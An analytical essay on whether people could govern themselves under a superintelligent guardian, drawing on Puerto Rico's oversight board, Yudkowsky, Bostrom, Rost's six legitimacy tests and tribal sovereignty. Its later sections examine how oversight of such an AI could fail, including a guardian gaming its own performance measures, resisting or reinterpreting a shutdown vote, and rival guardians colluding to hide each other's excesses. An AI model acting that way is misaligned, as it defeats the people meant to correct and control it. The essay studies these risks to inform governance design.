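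The migration has other drawbacks. The 560 newcomers have given up the local laws they liked best. They also outnumber the 140 original residents who stayed, so they could vote to change the laws that drew those residents there. The result also depends on how strongly people feel. If the ban lowers an objector's score by only 1 point, she gets 9 by staying and 8 by moving, so nobody moves, although 700 of the 1,000 people still want the rule changed. A referendum would have counted those 700. Relying on migration also gives almost no weight to people who cannot easily move, such as the nine-year-old or one of the wives in Saharso's study.

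Somebody must also choose which rules to test and how many moves are enough. If the guardian chooses, it still controls what people can change. Some rules could never be tested. Embryo editing in one colony mostly affects the people who live there, but a rival superintelligence built in one colony could threaten all five, so the guardian could not suspend the ban on building one in any colony, however many people wanted to move.

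## Self-government when a guardian prevents the worst outcomes

A guardian that never suspends its rules can still leave people many decisions, but it limits what those decisions can lead to. If it prevents wars, for example, voters can elect a foolish, belligerent leader without risking a war.

The stakes of a decision are the gap between its best and worst permitted results. A guardian limits the stakes by blocking the worst results. People choose as freely as before but can do less damage.

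An imaginary town of 20,000 people votes on a new water treatment plant. A safe plant costs $10 million. A cheap one costs $4 million but has a 5 per cent chance of one day letting through a germ that kills 400 people. On average, the cheap plant causes 20 deaths and saves $6 million, or $300,000 per death. American regulators value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so by their standards the town should clearly buy the safe plant.

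Now suppose a guardian monitors the water and cleans it before anyone dies. If the cheap plant fails, some people are ill for a few days and the town pays $2 million for repairs, which brings its total bill to $6 million, still less than the cost of the safe plant. The guardian has reduced the stakes from 400 lives to a few million dollars, so the cheap plant is now the right choice. If a hundred towns reason this way, about five plants will fail, and the guardian will have to prevent five disasters that careful towns would have prevented themselves.

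The guardian could charge for its help, but the town would have only a 5 per cent chance of paying. To make the cheap plant as expensive on average as the safe one, the guardian would have to charge $120 million per rescue, or $6,000 per resident.

A guardian as limited as Neyman's night watchman would not intervene over bad plumbing, because it is not an act of war. Under such a guardian, most of a town council's decisions would matter as much as they do now. The more a guardian prevents, the more the following objection matters.

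### The playground objection

Children on a playground make real decisions. They pick teams, invent rules and throw out cheats. But adults chose the equipment, put soft ground under the climbing frame and are watching from a bench. If a fight turns nasty, one of them will step in. The children know this and take risks they would not take alone in a quarry.

According to the playground objection, a people whose disasters are always averted lives permanently in a supervised playground. A councillor who stays up reading engineering reports is wasting her evening, since her mistakes cannot kill anyone. A campaigner who warns of catastrophe is always wrong. People admire those who built the sewers that ended cholera because they could have failed, and nobody under the guardian could do anything comparable. Nor could people forget the guardian and throw themselves into politics as if it mattered.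 They might be safe, rich and well treated, and still feel humoured.

The objection combines three claims: that the decisions are not serious because too little depends on them, that the citizens do not become responsible because they never live with the results of carelessness, and that somebody else sets the limit. Some of these can be true without the others. A climber who uses a rope has capped her own stakes, while a conscript in a battle faces deadly stakes within limits set entirely by other people. The claim about responsibility is the easiest to test against experience because it predicts how people behave.

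### Puerto Rico and its oversight board

No people has lived under a superintelligent guardian, but some have elected a government that an outside body could overrule to prevent one kind of disaster. Puerto Rico has had such a government since 2016. Its 3.2 million residents are US citizens who elect a governor and a legislature, but they cannot vote for president and have no voting member of Congress. The US Constitution lets Congress make the rules for territories, a power about as broad as the one Congress claims over Native American tribes. López-Santana argues in *Puerto Rico and an Unfulfilled PROMESA* that Congress is still willing to use this power.

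By 2016 Puerto Rico's government had run deficits for 16 years in a row and owed more than $70 billion. *PROMESA Turns 10* (Archer, 2026) explains why it could not go bankrupt. A 1984 amendment shut Puerto Rico out of the bankruptcy process for American local governments, and in June 2016 the US Supreme Court ruled out the island's own substitute. Later that month Congress provided a way out by passing the Puerto Rico Oversight, Management, and Economic Stability Act, or PROMESA. Alvin Velázquez, a law professor who chaired a committee of creditors in the island's case, told Archer that the agencies of a US state could have used bankruptcy law and an independent country could have renegotiated its debts.

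PROMESA let Puerto Rico restructure its debts under a Financial Oversight and Management Board (FOMB), which Puerto Ricans call *la junta*. The president appoints its seven members, six of them from lists that congressional leaders supply, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Puerto Rican taxpayers fund the board but do not elect any of its members.

The board's main power is over the budget. If the governor and legislature fail to pass one that complies with the board's fiscal plan, the board submits its own, and the law treats it as approved. The governor must also send the board each new law within seven business days. According to the text on FindLaw, the elected government may not supervise the board or pass any law that would defeat the purposes of the act, "as determined by the Oversight Board", which lets the board interpret its own mandate. López-Santana notes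 that the courts have left political powers with the elected government and given the board a veto over fiscal matters, but that the two are hard to separate because economic decisions have social and political effects.

Diaz (2026) reports in *A fourth branch of government?* that the board has challenged 10 laws in court and objected to more than 60 pending measures over a decade. It has not always won. The legislature rejected early proposals to cut public pensions by 10 to 15 per cent, when nearly three-quarters of pensioners received less than $1,200 a month, and the final plan froze benefits instead. In 2019 legislators also failed to pass the law needed for a deal with the bondholders of the island's electricity company. David Skeel, who later chaired the board, now says the company would have had trouble paying what the deal required. The legislators' inaction seems to have kept the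 board from making a mistake.

In August 2025 President Trump sent dismissal notices to five members of the board and then to a sixth, who had called the dismissals a setback for Puerto Rico. The act allows a president to remove members only for cause. Three of the six sued, and a federal judge permanently blocked their removal on 1 September 2026, according to *Federal Judge Permanently Blocks Trump's Unlawful Federal Oversight and Management Board Firings* (2026), a statement by Democracy Defenders Fund, one of the groups that represented them. The other three had not contested their dismissal, and their seats were still vacant in August 2026, according to Delgado's *Donald Trump leaves three financial Oversight Board seats vacant* (2026). That leaves four members in office. In late November they began reviewing a ruling by Puerto Rico's Supreme Court that the extension of a major electricity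 contract was void.

The law protected the board's members from the president, which gives the framework some stability. But the dispute was between officials in Washington and appointees of earlier presidents, and no Puerto Rican institution had any say in it.

The board will end when it certifies that the government can borrow at reasonable rates and has kept its spending within its revenue for four fiscal years in a row under a stricter accounting standard. Congressional staff counted one such year in a July 2025 memo. El Nuevo Día's *10 years after PROMESA* (2026), an editorial in the island's main newspaper, questions even the progress so far because the latest audited accounts are for 2022. The stricter standard would first apply to the 2027 budget. Skeel and his colleagues originally thought they might need about four years in all.

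### Results, and what residents think of the board

The board has done much of what Congress asked of it. Morales (2026) reports in *Puerto Rico Debt and Oversight Board Explained* that the board says it has cut the debt from over $70 billion to $37 billion, while López-Santana puts the cut at 58 per cent. The board also claims to have saved Puerto Rico $76 billion, but Pasquines (2026) notes in *Financial Oversight and Management Board for Puerto Rico releases 2025 annual report* that this includes savings from "avoided legislation". Some of the $76 billion is therefore money that elected legislators would have chosen to spend.

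It is unclear how much of the recovery is due to the board. Skeel and Velázquez, who disagree about much else, both credit much of it to some $60 billion in federal disaster relief, which raised tax revenue. Residents still face frequent blackouts, days without running water and rising costs. The board was never supposed to prevent most of these problems, but López-Santana blames the rising costs partly on payments to bondholders.

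There is less evidence about how residents regard the board. Atiles (2026), in *Control Board Colonialism*, writes that most people in Puerto Rico see a calamity, but he is a strong critic of the board and this is his judgement, not a survey result. The governor, Jenniffer González-Colón, has called for the board to leave "immediately", although she belongs to the same party as the president who appoints it. In its editorial, El Nuevo Día calls federal oversight necessary but hopes it will not last forever.

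Puerto Rico offers some support for the playground objection about responsibility. Bradley Wendt, a former adviser to the US Treasury, praises the law because it made "the hard, hard decisions" that no elected politician would have made. Velázquez sees this as the problem and thinks removing the board would take away politicians' excuse for doing nothing. Slavin (2026) reports in *PROMESA at 10* that many observers see better budgets but no improvement in the political culture. But that culture had produced 16 years of deficits before the board existed, so the evidence shows at most that supervision did not fix it.

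The claim that decisions under an outside limit are not serious has less support. In 2019, three years after PROMESA, huge street protests over offensive private messages forced Governor Ricardo Rosselló to resign. Puerto Ricans clearly still took their government seriously. The pension dispute was serious too, since the legislature's refusal affected how much many poor pensioners had to live on.

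In Puerto Rico, unlike in the water example, the board restrains a government by imposing painful budgets, and the people it protects suffer the effects. An ideal guardian would prevent the deaths and ask for nothing in return. Puerto Rico is therefore weak evidence about a life in which nothing terrible can happen, but good evidence about living under a limit that somebody else controls. Atiles expects that neither the residents nor their elected representatives will have a say in when the board leaves.

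### Limits that democracies already accept

Defenders of a guardian can reply that every constitutional democracy limits how badly its elections can turn out, and that those elections still matter. Germany's parliament could not abolish democracy even by a unanimous vote, because Article 79 of the constitution forbids it. Courts in many countries strike down laws that would let the police torture suspects. Deposit insurance protects the savings of people who voted for reckless banking policies.

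This reply works fairly well against the claim that capped decisions are not serious. But constitutions mostly restrict what governments may do to people deliberately and do much less about negligence. The German constitution would not stop the town from buying the cheap plant, and 400 lives would still depend on the vote. A guardian that also prevented the results of negligence would go well beyond anything democracies have tried.

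In 1901 the American jurist James Bradley Thayer worried that judges could weaken the public's sense of responsibility. He thought that if courts too readily corrected legislators' mistakes, the public would lose the habit of correcting them itself. Yet Dutch voters, whose courts may not strike down an act of parliament for breaching the constitution, do not seem clearly more responsible than German voters, whose constitutional court can. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that a moderate limit on what voters can decide does little harm.

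The reply does not answer the complaint that somebody else sets the limit, because citizens of a democracy can usually change their constitution. The Western Allies, who then occupied West Germany, commissioned its constitution and had to approve it in 1949. Germans have since come to treat it as their own, but they also kept the right to replace it, and the occupation ended.

### Purpose without catastrophe

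Another reply is that decisions can matter a great deal even when nobody's life depends on them. Whether a town floods a valley for a reservoir, or which language its schools teach in, will shape people's lives for generations. A defender of capped stakes can also ask whether 400 people should die now and then so that the other residents take their council seriously. Most objectors would say no, and would add that they want people, rather than a guardian, to prevent such deaths. But then their complaint is about who is in charge rather than how much is at stake.

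Yudkowsky considered the question in *Amputation of Destiny*, a December 2008 essay about Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. The Culture's people live for about four centuries in perfect health while superintelligent Minds run everything that matters. Their games are brilliant but have no "enduring consequences, woven into the story of your life". Whether a decision has enduring consequences is a better test than whether anyone might die, and the vote on the reservoir passes it. Yudkowsky also argued that relieving suffering cannot give life a lasting meaning, since someday there will be nobody left to rescue. Similarly, if politics were worthwhile only because it averts disasters, it would become less worthwhile with every success.

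Yudkowsky still thought that the Culture had gone badly wrong. The Minds do not need the humans, "and yet the humans need to be needed". He compared the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who defeats the White Witch himself while four children merely accompany him. He did not think it would help to give people small jobs that a Mind could do better and faster. He proposed keeping superintelligences off the "local playing field" of human-level people, or else designing those people with different emotions. A reader objected that the Culture needs its Minds because someone will always try to seize power by force. A guardian could satisfy both of them if it stopped such people and otherwise stayed off the field. This compromise is much weaker if the guardian also manages the water supply.

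People seem to seek out difficulty even when life is easy. In a comment on *High Challenge*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, a reader who described himself as fairly wealthy and quite fit reported spending just over 1,000 hours in three years on the computer game World of Warcraft. His example shows that comfort need not destroy motivation, but it doesn't answer the objection that politics would turn into a game.

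Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) starts from a more extreme situation, in which machines do everything better than people and nothing vital depends on human effort. Bostrom distinguishes shallow from deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, people lose their jobs but still have reasons to exercise, cook or study. In deep redundancy, they lose those reasons as well, because a pill can keep them fit and a machine can put knowledge directly into their heads. He thinks that pleasure, rich experience and activities that people enjoy for their own sake would survive. People could also adopt goals that include their own effort. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it herself, so no machine can do that for her. Other purposes would come from traditions and relationships. A friend who wants you to remember her birthday, for example, will not be satisfied if your software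 remembers it.

If residents want to govern themselves, no machine can do it for them, however well it would run the town. Bostrom's account therefore gives people a reason to keep voting and arguing even when a guardian could always choose better, and it offers an answer to the claim that their decisions cannot be serious. But this reason holds only if people still care about governing themselves, and a generation that has never seen a government fail might not. The account also leaves open who sets the limits on residents' decisions.

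### Fixed rules and case-by-case rescue

Yudkowsky argued in *Free to Optimize* (January 2009) that it matters how a guardian prevents a disaster. He had once thought it absurd that courts follow old decisions when newer judges know more, but he changed his mind when he learned that the point is to make the law predictable, so that people can plan. On this view the law exists to give people an environment in which they can improve their own futures, and it does not have to make the world perfect.

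He saw two dangers in help from something much stronger than the people it helps. The help may be so thorough that the outcome no longer depends on their choices, or they may trust it so much that they stop trying. He thought a superintelligence might be able to hide how reliable its help was, but he rejected that solution because people want to steer their own lives, not merely believe that they do.

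His example of the first danger is an AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you $250. You seem to have done almost all the work. But if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that too and given you the full million. Yudkowsky compares it with an AI that gives you $1,000,000 whatever you are going to do:

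| | You work | You do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $999,750 | $0 |
| AI that tops you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| AI that gives everyone $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |

The AI that gives everyone a million provides 4,000 times as much money as the other one, but it interferes less with your life because everything you earn still affects how much you end up with. One reader suggested testing any kind of help by whether differences in outcomes are proportional to differences in what people do.

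The guardian that quietly cleans the town's water fails this test, because nobody dies whichever plant the town buys. It could instead fit every plant in the world with a valve that closes when the water is dangerous, and publish exactly how the valve works. Nobody would die, but a town whose plant failed would have no tap water until it repaired the plant. If the repair took two months and cost each of the 20,000 residents $100 a day, the town would lose $120 million. That gives the town a reason to buy the safe plant, and the councillor a reason to read the engineering reports. Yudkowsky's Sysop would have worked in much the same way, refusing an act with an "illegal operation" error and leaving people to plan around the refusal.

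This is the best answer to the claim that citizens do not become responsible, and it restores some seriousness, but it demands a lot of the guardian. During those two months, 20,000 people will beg for help from a guardian that could repair the plant in a minute. If it gave in even once, every other town would learn to beg. Yudkowsky expected people to pray to anything that resembled a god, and he wanted a guardian's rules to be as stable and understandable as gravity, which nobody prays to because it does not adapt to anyone's needs.

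A reader of the essay doubted that such rules are possible. Cruelty, fraud and other things people want to prevent are complicated, so applying a rule against them may take intelligence, which would put people back under the judgement of an alien mind. Germs in water are an easy case because an instrument can count them. Yudkowsky conceded that existing legal systems do badly by his standard, since nobody can even know all the regulations.

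PROMESA contains both kinds of limit. A government can plan for the requirement to balance its budget four years running, at least once everyone agrees on the accounting. But legislators find out what the ban on any law that the board thinks would defeat the act's purposes covers only when the board objects, so they can't plan for it. If Congress replaced the board with a short, fixed formula for deficits, Puerto Rico's politicians would probably become more careful, because they would have nobody to blame or appeal to. But Congress would have written the formula and could rewrite it, and Puerto Rico would still have no vote in Congress.

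## A bounded AI authority that humans can override

Puerto Ricans cannot vote out the board that overrules their government. The designers of a guardian could give the governed that power. Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, describes one way to do so in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. He specified the arrangement to test it against the conditions that political theorists set for rightful authority, and he concludes that it fails most of them. He does not recommend it or claim that anyone could build it.

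In Rost's arrangement, a superintelligence is one part of a system with several levels of government. A constitution limits it to one kind of work, such as checking that states keep their treaties, watching for threats to humanity's survival, or solving problems that governments cannot solve separately. National, regional and local governments keep full authority over everything else. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the superintelligence, and they must reauthorise it at regular intervals.

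On paper, humans set the limits of the guardian's authority and have the means to enforce them. Neyman's treaty can also be amended, but only if the major powers agree, and his watchman keeps operating until they do. Rost's guardian has to win renewal. He assumes that it at least tries to carry out its mandate, since a constitution would be of little use otherwise.

### Six tests and their human precedents

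Rost considers a proposal inadequate if it fails any of his six conditions, and he concedes that existing bodies of unelected experts don't fully meet them. He first applies each condition to a human institution whose members know more than the people they answer to, but not overwhelmingly more.

Rost adopts the philosopher John Rawls's view that an authority is legitimate only if it can justify its power with reasons accessible to all citizens. His precedent is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The developer kept the program's workings secret. The court required warnings about its limitations and let it inform sentences but not determine them. Researchers later found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information.

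Rost calls this problem opacity, and the developer could have ended it by publishing the method. A superintelligence might instead be incomprehensible, meaning that nobody could follow its reasoning even with full access to it. A judge's 200-page opinion is difficult, but a diligent reader can follow it because she and the judge have the same kind of mind.

Rost uses the central bank as the baseline for accountability. An accountable body works in the open, answers questions about its decisions and faces consequences for bad ones. Central banks publish minutes, their governors testify to legislators, and politicians choose the next governor. These checks work because legislators, with help from staff economists, can tell whether inflation is on target. If a superintelligence's overseers cannot judge its explanations, they learn little from its testimony.

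A corrigible AI accepts correction, including shutdown, even when it has incentives to resist. The Roman Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency, with full authority for at most six months and a duty to preserve the constitution. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the post, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks this worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he hadn't. But in 44 BC Julius Caesar, who controlled the army, became dictator for life.

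The European Commission is the precedent for non-domination. Nobody elects it directly, yet it has wide regulatory powers over the EU's member states. Committees of national experts examine its proposals, the European Parliament can take back powers it has delegated, and courts can strike down the Commission's actions. Critics such as Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix think Europeans still lack a real political contest over its policies. If a superintelligence took the Commission's place, the experts might be unable to assess its proposals, and the courts might be unable to tell whether it had exceeded its powers. The usual republican remedy for domination is to reform the institution, but Rost doubts this would help here, because the domination comes from the difference in ability.

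Subsidiarity is the principle that the lowest level of government able to do a job should do it. Under the EU's Lisbon Treaty, national parliaments have eight weeks to object that a draft law breaks this principle. Objections that carry a third of the parliaments' votes trigger a "yellow card", after which the Commission must review the draft but may keep it. Twelve parliaments triggered the first yellow card in 2012, against a draft regulation on the right to strike known as Monti II. The Commission withdrew the draft but cited a lack of support among governments in the Council as the reason. The scholars Federico Fabbrini and Katarzyna Granat argue that most of the parliaments had objected to the policy itself and not to its being made at EU level.

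A superintelligence would put this principle under constant pressure, since it could do nearly every job better than the level below. Rost expects its mandate to grow in three ways, each of which calls for its own defence:

- Legislatures hand it more work because it did the first job well. A constitution that is hard to amend would slow them down.
- It exceeds its mandate in an emergency, and a grateful public approves afterwards. Governments could agree rules for emergencies in advance.
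- Problems overlap, so nobody can say exactly where its domain ends. An independent body could rule on the boundary.

The mandate in Libya widened because its enforcers could not protect civilians without doing more. Rost's guardian would instead gain power by succeeding, with the consent of elected legislatures. Each grant of power might be sensible and democratic, but after enough of them the legislatures would have little left to do.

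Resilience is the ability to survive a failure. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, banks held too little capital, and national regulators supervised their own parts of the system while nobody watched the whole. Governments later added new layers of supervision, but they gave the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, no enforcement power and set capital requirements lower than some independent analysts thought necessary. Rost infers that designers should build in resilience before a failure, because the interests that made a system fragile will also shape its repair. A single superintelligence is a single point of failure, and if its objectives had decayed, its intelligence would not help it notice.

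Rost sorts the results by what it would take to repair them:

| Test | Human precedent | Rost's finding for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Sentencing with COMPAS | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Fails with present technology, which may improve |
| Corrigibility | Roman dictators | Fails with present technology, though Rost calls this contested |
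| Non-domination | European Commission | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | The 2012 yellow card | Structural failure that better design might repair |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might repair |

A structural failure is one that would persist however engineers built the system, as long as it fitted the specification.

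### Why the checks fail together

Rost's central result is that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would fail together under a superintelligence, because all three depend on whether the overseers can judge the agent for themselves. A human institution can do badly on one of these tests and well on another. A central bank, for example, may be secretive about its reasoning but still have to answer to a committee, and its governor can be replaced at the next appointment.

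Suppose a legislature has three checks on an agency, and each misses one bad decision in five. If the checks are independent, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of the bad decisions, or one in 125. If all three rely on the same ability to understand the decision, whatever gets past one gets past the others, and the legislature misses one bad decision in five, as it would with a single check.

One objection is that Rost chose tests a superintelligence was bound to fail. He takes them from democratic theory, which assumes that citizens can follow and contest what their rulers do, and applies them to a ruler he has defined as beyond their understanding. He replies that the tests give varied results for human institutions: central banks largely pass the accountability test, for example, while COMPAS partly fails the legitimacy test. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions,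 but not that any superintelligence could have passed them.

His result also follows partly from his definitions. He calls a difference in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer judge the agent well enough for the checks to work, so the checks fail under a radical difference by definition. It is uncertain whether a superintelligence with one narrow job would be that hard to judge, because people may be able to judge how it does that job even if they can't follow its reasoning in general.

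### Three routes to accepting correction

A superintelligence that people can correct is one that accepts limits it could escape. Rost finds three ways in which this might happen, and doubts each of them:

- It sincerely values accepting correction. This is the hope behind most current training, but Rost regards it as the alignment problem over again, because someone still has to give the agent that value and know that they have succeeded.
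- Its construction makes escape impossible, however clever it is. Researchers are working on this, but nobody has demonstrated it for a system at that level.
- It is not capable enough to escape. In that case it isn't the superintelligence that the arrangement called for.

Rost slightly underrates the value of accepting correction. He has already assumed that the agent tries to carry out its mandate, which includes the clause that lets humans dissolve it. An agent that meant to honour the whole mandate would shut down after a valid vote. But the assumption doesn't settle which votes are valid. If 52 per cent of the delegates vote to dissolve the agent, and it has evidence that a government bribed some of them, it must decide whether to obey, and so must interpret the one clause that is supposed to control it.

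He adds that a capable agent might reason its way to accepting correction because it can govern well only if people trust it. He is unsure whether this differs from valuing correction in the first place. It would matter a good deal to a republican, because the agent would lose this reason to obey if it became strong enough to govern without people's trust.

If people solved corrigibility, Rost's verdict on non-domination would also need revising. Rost puts corrigibility among the problems that technical progress might solve and non-domination among those that need new theory. But Pettit's definition of non-domination depends on whether anyone controls the power to interfere, and people who can reliably switch off a guardian have some control over it, even if they cannot follow any of its reasoning. Solving corrigibility would therefore partly secure non-domination, but not fully, because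 people who cannot tell a good decision from a bad one will not know when to use the switch.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of present-day AI governance based on the same six tests, makes a similar distinction. As the gap in ability between AI and its overseers grows, oversight weakens most where overseers have to follow the AI's reasoning, and less where they only have to intervene from outside.

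People could also become so dependent on the guardian that they can no longer use the switch. Rost expects a higher authority that works well to gradually displace the governments below it through routine. Suppose the guardian has checked arms treaties for thirty years and governments have long since dismissed their own inspectors. Refusing to renew its mandate would end inspections altogether, so the delegates would renew it even if they had serious doubts. Governments could prevent this by keeping human inspectors trained, or by suspending the guardian for a month every few years to find out whether they can manage without it. They would have to pay for a second system that looked unnecessary in every year it wasn't used.

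### Judging the guardian by its results

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" suggests that a guardian's authority could be legitimate even if people can't follow its reasoning. On this view, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people act on reasons they already have. A hiker who wants to get off a mountain alive does better by following a guide than by trusting her own judgement, and she doesn't need to know how the guide assesses the snow. But she needs some way to know that the guide is good, such as how many earlier parties returned safely.

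Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy but sees two obstacles. The guardian would change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it. It would also understand the measures of its performance better than the people using them, and could shape those measures. People could choose better measures only if they understood how the measures relate to what they value, and the guardian might be the only one who understood that.

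How serious these obstacles are depends on the AI's job. If states normally started one war every two years on average, the chance of a decade without any would be under 1 per cent. A watchman that produced such a decade would have given voters strong evidence that it worked before its first renewal, and it would struggle to hide a war. This favours a narrow mandate like Neyman's, and Rost himself suggests confining a superintelligence to areas where people can assess outcomes.

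A guardian's success at preventing rare disasters is much harder to judge. Suppose that without a guardian there would be a 2 per cent chance each year of a large biological attack. There would still be about a 67 per cent chance of twenty years without one, so twenty quiet years under a guardian would be very weak evidence that it was preventing attacks. It would take nearly 150 quiet years before the chance of such a run by luck alone fell to 5 per cent. People deciding every decade whether to renew the mandate would have almost no evidence of how well the guardian was doing the task for which they most wanted it.

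Results are also a poor guide to whether the guardian does too much. When it closes the town's vaccine laboratory, no plague follows, whether the laboratory was about to cause one or was harmless. A guardian could therefore close many harmless laboratories and still appear to be successfully preventing plagues.

People could ask the guardian for evidence as well as results. It might find a dangerous laboratory by reasoning that no human could follow, and then show a panel of biologists the virus in the freezer. As Rost argues, a superintelligence would lose its advantage if it had to reason only in ways that humans understand. But it may still be able to give evidence that they can check, since checking an answer is often much easier than finding one.

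This would cover many of the cases that trouble the town's residents, but not those where the guardian has to act on a prediction, before there is a virus to show. The constitution could forbid the guardian to act on predictions alone, but people would then have to accept that it would act too late to stop some attacks.

### Weaker AIs as judges, and several guardians

Where humans cannot check the evidence themselves, AIs they trust might do it for them. Rost notes that weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger models. People could test an AI slightly more capable than themselves on questions whose answers they know, use it to judge a somewhat better one, and repeat this with more capable AIs until they reach the guardian.

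Errors add up along such a chain. If each judge in a ten-step chain has a 95 per cent chance of being right about the system above it, the chance that all ten are right is about 60 per cent. Using several different judges at each step would raise the figure, provided they did not all make the same mistakes. AIs trained on similar data may well do so, and the checks would again fail together.

The residents would also rely on judges whose work they could not fully check. People already do this when they trust an auditor with a company's accounts, which seems tolerable because they can dismiss the auditor and hire another. An AI judge could also be much less dangerous than the guardian if it commands no robots and can only publish its opinion, because people can ignore it and its power over them is limited to persuasion. This reduces domination without anyone having to match the guardian's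 intelligence.

Rost tested a single guardian because it is the simplest case. He concedes that several guardians, with different objectives and the power to check one another, would do better on resilience and non-domination, and he suggests that any workable proposal may need them. Ordinary people might gain most from help in arguing their case. A town that cannot contest the closure of its laboratory could ask a rival guardian to look for flaws in the decision and explain them in terms a human court could follow. The court would then judge between two experts, as courts often do.

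That would give the town something like the contestation Pettit requires, as long as the rivals really compete. But they may find it easier to bargain with each other than to argue before judges who understand neither of them. They could agree to overlook each other's excesses, and possibly no human could tell.

Rost's own precedent is also mixed evidence for having several guardians. He describes the regulators before 2008 as centralised and without backups, but he also calls national supervision fragmented. Several guardians could also leave gaps between their mandates unless their duties overlapped, in which case they would need a rule for settling disagreements.

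### Who holds the switch

Microsoft and the American and Chinese governments all declared in 2026 that AI should stay under human control. In September, Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), which is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

The code would require Microsoft's models to communicate in ways that humans can understand and never to resist correction or shutdown, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). A model would have to count any breach of the code as a failure even if it had finished its task, so it could not use the finished task to justify escaping control. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не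 обманювати людей*, reports that the code also takes priority over the wishes of individual users, and quotes a clause forbidding models to use deception, collusion or other means to stop authorised people or systems from reliably steering, changing or switching them off.

Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, said the company would use the code to train its models after a six-week public consultation. Microsoft is therefore relying on Rost's first route, a model that has learned to accept correction, and Rost's doubt about whether anyone could be sure of the result applies to Microsoft's approach.

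It is fairly clear who should be authorised to override an office assistant, but for an AI that enforces rules on states, this is the most important question in the design. If a company's engineers could switch the guardian off, the government with power over the company could order them to do it on the eve of an invasion. A guardian that obeyed everyone could not restrain anyone, so it has to resist shutdown by some people, and its makers must decide which.

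Rost requires that identifiable human institutions hold the power to override, but he does not say how many of them must agree. Suppose twelve governments share the power. If any one of them can suspend the guardian, an aggressor will suspend it and attack. If all twelve must agree, as in Neyman's treaty, one government can keep a bad guardian running. If seven are enough, seven can suspend it and then attack the other five. The drafters could delay any suspension by a year to give the five time to arm, but a guardian that had gone wrong would then stay in power for that year.

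At the White House in September, Xi Jinping urged that AI remain "under human control" while President Trump resisted curbs on it (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). But they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi repeated his appeal and Trump opposed global regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

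The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that the two presidents had also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

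Bessent was talking about AIs that serve a country's own armed forces, where a general or a president can give the order. Neyman's watchman serves no country. Destroying Russia's weapons to save Poland would be a major military operation, so Bessent's rule would require a human to be involved. A Russian would refuse, and if an American decided, Russians would see the watchman as an American weapon. A panel from many countries would be more acceptable to both, but it would also need authority over the United States, and Trump had just rejected much weaker global rules in Shenzhen.

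## Tribal sovereignty in the United States

About 575 Native American tribes govern themselves inside the United States. They elect councils and run courts, police forces and schools, and on many matters a tribe's law applies on its land when the surrounding state's law does not. American law treats this authority as the tribes' own, older than the Constitution, but under a doctrine called plenary power, Congress can shrink or abolish it by an ordinary vote. The tribes are therefore in much the same position as a hypothetical town governing itself under a superintelligent guardian, and two centuries of records show how the United States has treated them.

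### A ward and his guardian

By the 1820s the Cherokees had schools, courts and a written constitution modelled on that of the United States. The United States had recognised their territory in a series of treaties, but Georgia claimed part of it. In 1828 and 1829 Georgia's legislature divided that part among five counties, annulled all Cherokee laws and barred Indians from testifying in most cases that involved a white person. Under the new laws, a Cherokee official who carried out a death sentence under Cherokee law was to be hanged for murder.

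The Cherokees appealed to the federal government, which had guaranteed their land by treaty. Presidents Monroe and Adams had said they would protect the tribe by force if necessary. The treaties had not changed when Andrew Jackson became president in 1829, but he replied that he had "no power to protect them against the laws of Georgia", according to the complaint summarised in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia* (1831).

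The Cherokees then asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia, using a clause in the Constitution that lets foreign states sue American ones. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled that they could not sue under it, because he considered the tribes "domestic dependent nations" rather than foreign states. Their relation to the United States, he wrote, resembled "that of a ward to his guardian", and they looked to its government for protection and "rely upon its kindness and its power". The slave in the republican example relies on a kind master in the same way. Marshall's ruling left the Cherokees with very little recourse, because they could not sue as a foreign state and were not citizens who could vote.

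A year later Marshall went much further in their favour. Georgia had sentenced Samuel Worcester, a missionary, to four years of hard labour for living among the Cherokees without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court held that the tribes were self-governing political communities under federal protection and that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land.

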